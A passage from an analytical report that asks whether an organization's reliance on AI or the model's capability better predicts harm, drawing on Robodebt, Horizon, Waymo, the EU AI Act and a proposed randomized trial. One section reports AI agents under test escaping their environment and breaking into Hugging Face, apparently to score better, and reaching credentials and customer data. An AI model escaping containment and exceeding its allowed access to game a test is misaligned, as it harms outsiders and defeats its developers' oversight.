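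Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, however. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software gets one balance in 10,000 wrong. It would be 99.99% accurate but would still produce 52 false shortfalls a year. If the institution assumed that each one was theft, it could prosecute hundreds of innocent people over a decade. Such a system would pass an accuracy test that might have exposed Robodebt.

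### Amount of reliance or lack of correction

Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and Horizon are well known because they ended badly, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose four out of five organizations that rely heavily on automation have no good way to correct its errors. Three picked at random would then all lack one about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), even if error correction were unrelated to harm. Adding TCAS doesn't remove this selection bias, because it was chosen for its good record. Incident databases are also biased toward failures, so only a comparison that includes ordinary organizations could show whether error correction is related to harm.

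The Australian department's history provides a slightly better comparison, since the department used the same kind of tax data before and during Robodebt. A discrepancy was a reason to investigate under the manual process, but under Robodebt it became a debt unless the person disproved it. However, the number of reviews also rose enormously, and nobody knows how many wrong debts the manual process produced.

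With those reservations, the cases suggest that harm depends less on how much an organization relies on a system than on whether it can detect and correct the system's errors. Decision share was high for Robodebt and TCAS but formally low in the Dutch and Post Office cases. In all three harmful cases, the people who suffered from an error could rarely prove it, and those who could prove it couldn't get the system changed.

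The amount of reliance still matters, because it determines how quickly the damage grows:

Wrong decisions = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until correction

If an agency issues 1,000 debts a week and 30% are wrong, it will have made 1,200 mistakes if it corrects the fault after four weeks, but 46,800 if it takes three years. Halving the number of debts would halve both figures. Correcting the fault in four weeks instead of three years would prevent 97% of the mistakes.

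An evaluator could therefore ask how long an organization takes, after the first confirmed error, to correct the problem for everyone affected. None of the four parts of reliance includes this delay. The closest, checking by people, covers only errors that staff catch before acting. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that could shorten the delay in government. It recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek a review, that agencies publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving an outside body the power to audit such systems. That body could have made a difference in Robodebt only if it also had the power to stop the scheme, or if the government had at least been willing to act on its findings.

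## Reliance and model capability compared as predictors of harm

Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and Horizon did great harm with software that would have scored close to zero on any test of model capability. Cases like these suggest a general argument for judging deployments by reliance:

1. An AI output harms nobody until someone acts on it.
2. Reliance measures how much an organization acts on AI outputs.
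3. Tests of model capability don't measure this.
4. Therefore, reliance predicts harm better than capability does.

Even if all three premises were true, they wouldn't show that reliance predicts harm better than capability does. A wrong insurance payment requires both an incorrect figure and a company that pays it. Someone could therefore argue equally well that capability is the better predictor, because an output does no harm unless it is wrong, and capability tests measure how often outputs are wrong while reliance doesn't.

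Whether reliance or model capability better predicts harm depends partly on which varies more among the organizations being compared. Alder and Birch run the same model, so only their difference in reliance can explain why Birch makes 140 more wrong payments a month. But if 50 insurers all relied on their models as Birch does, and those models had error rates from 1% to 20%, any differences in harm would come from the models.

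### Harm that needs nobody to act on an output

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents ran on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test.

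According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruders reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no unauthorized software change that had shipped.

A measure of Hugging Face's reliance on AI would have given no warning of the intrusion, because none of its decisions depended on what OpenAI's agents produced. A high score could even have been misleading, because Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the intrusion. It noticed the intrusion by using language models to sort its security alerts, then used them to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because their safety filters couldn't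 tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face still relied on AI for the investigation, but it could replace the supplier by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

Measuring OpenAI's reliance on the agents wouldn't have helped much to predict the harm either, because OpenAI was testing them and not using their work. Capability was a better predictor in this case, since a model that couldn't find new security flaws couldn't have escaped by exploiting one. The harm also depended on how well OpenAI contained and monitored the test, which a capability score doesn't measure.

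The premise can still hold if a computer counts as "acting on an output" whenever it carries out an agent's command. But then much of the acting happens outside any organization that relies on the AI, so a measure of organizational reliance misses it.

Outages are a different kind of exception. When the AI stops at Larch, the benefits office, people go without money because the office has no output to act on. Reliance predicts that harm well when measured by fallback capacity rather than decision share. A more capable model doesn't help claimants during an outage because the office can't reach it.

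### What the two kinds of measurement leave out

A reliance figure reflects how much an organization acts on AI outputs only if it is measured properly. Birch's two auditors disagreed about its decision share, and many regulators have only survey answers about whether firms use AI. An adoption figure from such a survey could easily predict harm less accurately than a capability test, even if a good measure of reliance would predict it more accurately.

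Capability tests have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks for AI research focus mainly on software engineering, and that it is unclear how directly their results apply to real work. A model might score 99% on a public test of benefits law and still get 5% of Larch's cases wrong because many of the supporting documents are bad photographs of payslips.

A fair comparison of reliance and capability would match a careful measure of reliance with the model's error rate on the organization's own cases. Comparing a careful measure of reliance with a benchmark unlike those cases, or a crude adoption figure with a test tailored to them, mostly shows which one was measured more carefully.

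### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula includes both predictors:

Uncaught AI errors = decisions × AI share × error rate × share of errors missed

The share of decisions an organization leaves to AI and the share of AI errors it fails to catch are measures of reliance, while the AI's error rate is a measure of model capability. Suppose Spruce, a hypothetical housing agency, decides 10,000 applications a year. It first uses a weak model with a 5% error rate to decide 10% of applications, and staff miss 20% of the model's errors. A few years later, it uses a strong model with a 1% error rate to decide 90% of applications, and staff miss 80% of the model's errors. In both periods, people decide the remaining applications and get 3% of them wrong.

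| | Weak model, light reliance | Strong model, heavy reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by AI | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| AI errors | 50 | 90 |
| AI errors that nobody catches | 10 | 72 |
| Decisions by people | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People's errors | 270 | 30 |
| **Total uncaught errors** | **280** | **102** |

Uncaught AI errors at Spruce rose from 10 to 72 even though the model's error rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level, because Spruce gave the model nine times as many decisions and staff missed four times as large a share of its errors. Over the same period, the total number of wrong decisions fell by almost two-thirds, so greater reliance came with less harm overall, despite more harm from AI.

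An inspector looking for faults in AI systems should focus on the 72, but someone deciding whether Spruce should use the AI at all should focus on the total, because an applicant who wrongly loses a home is no better off if a person made the mistake.

Handing a decision to the AI reduces errors as long as the AI's uncaught error rate is lower than the error rate of the people it replaces. For Spruce's strong model, the uncaught error rate is 0.8% (1% × 80%), compared with 3% for people. If the model got 5% of Spruce's cases wrong, 360 AI errors would go uncaught and the total would be 390, more than with the weak model. Spruce's reliance would be the same either way, so no measure of reliance could distinguish a total of 102 errors from a total of 390.

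Reliance determines how much more harm a worse model would cause. Each additional percentage point in the AI's error rate adds two uncaught errors a year under light reliance and 72 under heavy reliance. A reliance measure may therefore be more useful for estimating the damage from a hidden fault or a bad update than for predicting how much harm an organization does now.

The formula treats every error as equally serious and assumes that people's error rate stays the same. The cases left to Spruce's staff may be the hardest ones, and the staff may be out of practice. If they got 10% of those cases wrong, the total would be 172, which is still below 280. The AI's 72 errors might also fall mostly on one group, such as applicants with irregular incomes, while people's errors are more scattered, and the total would not show that difference.

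### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are a case of heavy reliance with little harm. The cars do all the driving, so their decision share is close to 100%. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of an estimated 1,020.

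Waymo calculated these figures itself, but two checks broadly support them. The human rate includes an upward correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes.

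The two analyses agree less about individual cities. Waymo finds its biggest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. For crashes that a person would typically report to the police, IIHS found only 35% fewer in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. The analyses count different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which may explain some of the gap.

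Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies relatively little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. So the benefit of relying on the cars depends heavily on how often human drivers crash in the same city, just as Spruce's benefit depends on how often its staff are wrong.

Ranking taxi services by reliance alone would put Waymo among the most dangerous. Decision share also wouldn't distinguish Waymo from other driverless services, because the cars do all the driving in each. Crash rates could distinguish them, but only if the companies published their mileage. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo had disclosed how far its cars drove.

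Automating less of the driving isn't necessarily safer. Partial automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise, requires a driver to stay alert and ready to take over. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. If so, harm might be greatest at intermediate levels of automation, and the rule that more reliance means more risk would fail even if the technology stayed the same.

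Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how its cars perform on freeways, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred the driverless cars from freeways on November 11, six days after three of them entered an active construction closure. Another had tried to get around police cars that were controlling traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The cars had no driver on either kind of road, so decision share couldn't have revealed that they handled construction zones badly, though a test of that ability might have.

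The company had already paused freeway rides and made changes after similar incidents in May. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's vehicles and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. He also pointed out that remote staff help when cars run into problems. The record is therefore evidence about the whole operation, including those staff, rather than an AI model working alone.

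### Counts of incidents

Most evidence of harm from AI leaves out the uses in which nothing went wrong, whereas Waymo's crash record includes the miles driven without a crash. Ibrahim and colleagues labeled 147 of 1,339 reported AI incidents (11%) as overreliance. A count like this can show that overreliance happens and what forms it takes. In one case, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented.

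Without a record of uneventful use, a rising incident count doesn't show that reliance is getting more dangerous. If incidents tripled while use grew tenfold, the number of incidents per use would fall by 70%.

The count is also uncertain. One of the researchers labeled 100 incidents without seeing the language models' answers and agreed with them on 78. The published results imply that this researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had not labeled that way. If the researcher and the models disagreed at the same rates across the whole database, the count would be about 310 instead of 147. This is a rough estimate, because Ibrahim and colleagues describe a sample of 50 incidents that the models had labeled as overreliance and 50 that they had not, while their results imply 37 and 63.

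A bigger problem for comparing predictors is that the instructions described overreliance partly as a lack of supervision that led to harm when an AI made errors, so harm was already part of what the models looked for. The count also doesn't account for how capable each system was, so it can't show whether weaker systems were involved more often.

Some of the other 1,192 incidents may have involved reliance, because the instructions also excluded privacy violations and ordinary AI errors. But the instructions excluded deepfake scams too, a common example of harm that a capable model can help cause without any organization relying on it.

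### Why capability and reliance rise together

Organizations tend to hand more work to better models, so their records rarely show the separate effects of reliance and capability. For example, if Spruce had bought the strong model and kept its reliance light, uncaught AI errors would have fallen from 10 to 2. Because Spruce also relied on the model more heavily, they rose to 72. An analyst who saw only the rise from 10 to 72 might wrongly blame the new model's accuracy.

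Data from many organizations would help separate the effects of capability and reliance only if the two weren't too closely correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, separating them would take about five times as much data as if they were uncorrelated (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3).

Other habits could distort the comparison. Many organizations automate low-stakes work first, which would make heavy reliance look safe. Organizations may also cut back after something goes wrong, so light reliance may be a result of harm rather than a protection against it. Waymo, for example, had no driverless freeway rides in late November because of the earlier incidents.

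#### The enrichment paradox

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model mathematically how capability and reliance could reinforce each other. In the model, *H* is people's skill, *D* is the share of tasks they delegate, and *K* is the AI's capability, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Change in *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

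In the skill equation, α is how fast people learn from the tasks they still do, β is how fast they forget when they delegate, and ε is a small term that lets people relearn from zero skill. In the delegation equation, γ is how strongly people respond when the AI is better than they are, and δ is social pressure to delegate. Delegating makes people less skilled, which widens the gap between them and the AI and leads them to delegate more.

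Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who started with skill of about 0.80 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. At a capability of 0.90, skill fell to 0.16, with the steepest drop near a capability of 0.85. The "paradox" is that a more capable AI left the simulated people much less skilled.

In this model, capability (*K*) damages skill only by leading people to delegate, because *K* appears only in the delegation equation. Someone who knew people's starting skill and how much they had delegated since could therefore predict their current skill without knowing *K*. This would be a good reason to measure reliance if the researchers had not assumed it when they wrote the equations.

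The evidence for the equations is weaker than the close fits suggest. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields, including colonoscopy and aviation, from a single observed decline. The curve was bound to match because they adjusted one rate to fit one number. They treated the Polish endoscopists as if they had used AI continuously, although those doctors did nearly half of their procedures without it. They also interpreted a finding that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38% fall in average skill, which assumes that nearly all the pilots would have passed before.

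A larger test used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet access as a proxy for delegation. The skill equation fitted the scores well, but many other things changed in those countries' schools over the two decades, and having internet access isn't the same as handing work to an AI. The test also left out the delegation equation, which connects the AI's capability to skill and is needed to produce the threshold.

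The threshold's location may depend on where the simulated people started, since 0.85 is just above their initial skill of 0.80. Park and colleagues report that different starting skills can lead to different outcomes under the same conditions. They compared AI benchmark scores with human experts' scores and concluded that GPT-4 had reached the threshold by March 2023. The studies of doctors and pilots since then don't show a collapse like the simulated one, though the model has no timescale in years for the collapse. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

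The simulation also stops at skill and doesn't calculate harm. As a rough illustration, suppose that the AI gets a share 1 − *K* of its cases wrong and that people catch a share *H* of those errors:

| AI capability (*K*) | Skill in the simulation (*H*) | Cases the AI gets wrong | Cases with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | About 0.80 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.85 | 0.59 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 10% | 8% |
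| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |

The rate of uncaught errors doubles as human skill collapses, then falls again because the AI makes so few errors. On these assumptions, AI is most dangerous when it is good enough that people stop checking its work but still makes enough errors to need checking. Identifying that point would require measuring both capability and reliance.

### The EU AI Act's two thresholds

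The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses numbers related to both capability and reliance. It puts extra duties, including model testing and reporting serious incidents, on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that trigger these duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power. It must consider the model's reach, among other factors. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model.

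Training compute is an indirect measure of capability, since developers can get more capability from the same compute as their methods improve. The number of business users is an indirect measure of reliance because it counts adoption. A bakery that tried a model once for a newsletter could count as much as a hospital that uses it for every discharge letter. If 200 benefits offices let one model decide all their cases, they would add only 200 to the count.

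The compute threshold also has more legal force. Passing it creates a presumption that the model belongs in the regulated group, although the provider can contest this. Passing the user threshold only helps establish one of several criteria for the Commission to weigh, which also include benchmark results and the number of end users.

Separate thresholds are hard to reconcile with the idea that hazard and exposure multiply. A model slightly below both thresholds could do more harm than one far above the compute threshold with hardly any users. But a rule that required a model to pass both would exclude a dangerous model that nobody had deployed yet. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened while OpenAI was still testing one of the models involved. Letting capability alone trigger duties, as the Act does, makes more sense for that kind of risk than for wrong decisions at a benefits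 office.

### A study that could separate them

None of this evidence measures reliance, capability and harm together across many organizations. Chan and colleagues observe that, even for AI research, little data exists on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. A decisive study would have to collect such data and separate the effects of model capability and reliance, which usually increase together.

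Researchers could separate the effects of reliance and model capability with a trial in benefits offices that handle the same kinds of cases. They would randomly give half the offices a supplier's newest model and the other half its previous one. Separately, they would randomly choose half the offices to have the AI decide cases and caseworkers review its decisions. In the other half, caseworkers would decide before seeing the AI's answer. All four combinations would be equally common, so heavier reliance would no longer be correlated with having the better model. The offices would need to consider all four combinations acceptable, and the researchers would need a rule for stopping early if any of the combinations hurt claimants.

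Before the trial, the researchers would record each model's public benchmark scores and measure its error rate on a random sample of the office's own old cases. They would also measure the office's fallback capacity and its staff's unaided accuracy. Once the new routine had settled, they would measure the AI's decision share and the proportion of planted errors that reviewers missed.

To measure harm, experts would later decide a random sample of cases again without knowing whether a person or the AI had made the original decision. They would record how serious each error was and how long the office took to correct it. The sample would have to include cases that people decided alone, or a study of Spruce would find the 72 uncaught AI errors and miss the 30 human ones.

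Researchers must also measure harm and the predictors on different cases. If they calculated the AI share, the error rate, the share of errors missed and the number of uncaught errors from the same cases, the formula would fit perfectly by arithmetic, so the fit would not show whether the predictors can predict harm.

#### How large it would have to be

If heavier reliance raised the rate of wrong final decisions from 1% to 1.5%, the trial would need about 7,750 reviewed decisions on each side, by the same calculation as for the colonoscopy clinics. But decisions from the same office tend to be similar, so each additional one provides less information. With 200 reviewed decisions per office and a correlation of 0.01 between decisions in the same office, the trial would need about three times as many decisions, or 116 offices on each side.

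The same 232 offices could be used to test the effect of the better model, because each comparison would use all of them. Testing whether reliance does more harm with the weaker model, as the formula implies, would take about four times as many offices to detect a difference of the same size. A national benefits system might have enough offices, but a group of hospitals probably wouldn't.

The researchers could then use some of the offices to build three predictions of harm, one from capability, one from reliance and one from both, and see which worked best in the remaining offices. This would be a better test than checking which predictor was statistically significant, because a small effect can be significant in a large study and still be of little use for choosing whom to inspect.

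#### From the trial to ordinary organizations

A trial would show the effect of changing the model or the way people use it. A regulator, however, wants to know which ordinary organizations are likely to do harm, and how well capability or reliance predicts that depends on how much organizations differ in each. If nearly all of them bought the same few models, reliance could be the better predictor even if a given improvement in the model had a larger effect on harm than a given change in reliance.

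The regulator would therefore also need to follow a random sample of ordinary organizations for several years, including those that never report an incident. Suppliers' updates would provide useful comparisons, because an update that reached Alder and Birch on the same day would change the model at both insurers before either had time to change how much it relied on the model. If Alder cut adjusters' jobs, that would change how well people checked the model while the model itself stayed the same.

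Some of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose could supply similar data from AI companies. They suggest that it could be a serious concern if the use of AI for high-stakes decisions and observed defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time. There are too few leading AI companies for a statistical comparison like the one for benefits offices, but each could compare its own teams.

Even the trial with 232 offices would provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. The experts would review 46,400 decisions, so they would have less than a 5% chance of seeing a type of failure that occurs once in a million decisions. They would also miss harm to outsiders like Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. For such failures, evidence about what the model can do and how well its developer contains it would have to come from sources other than the decisions of organizations that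 use it.
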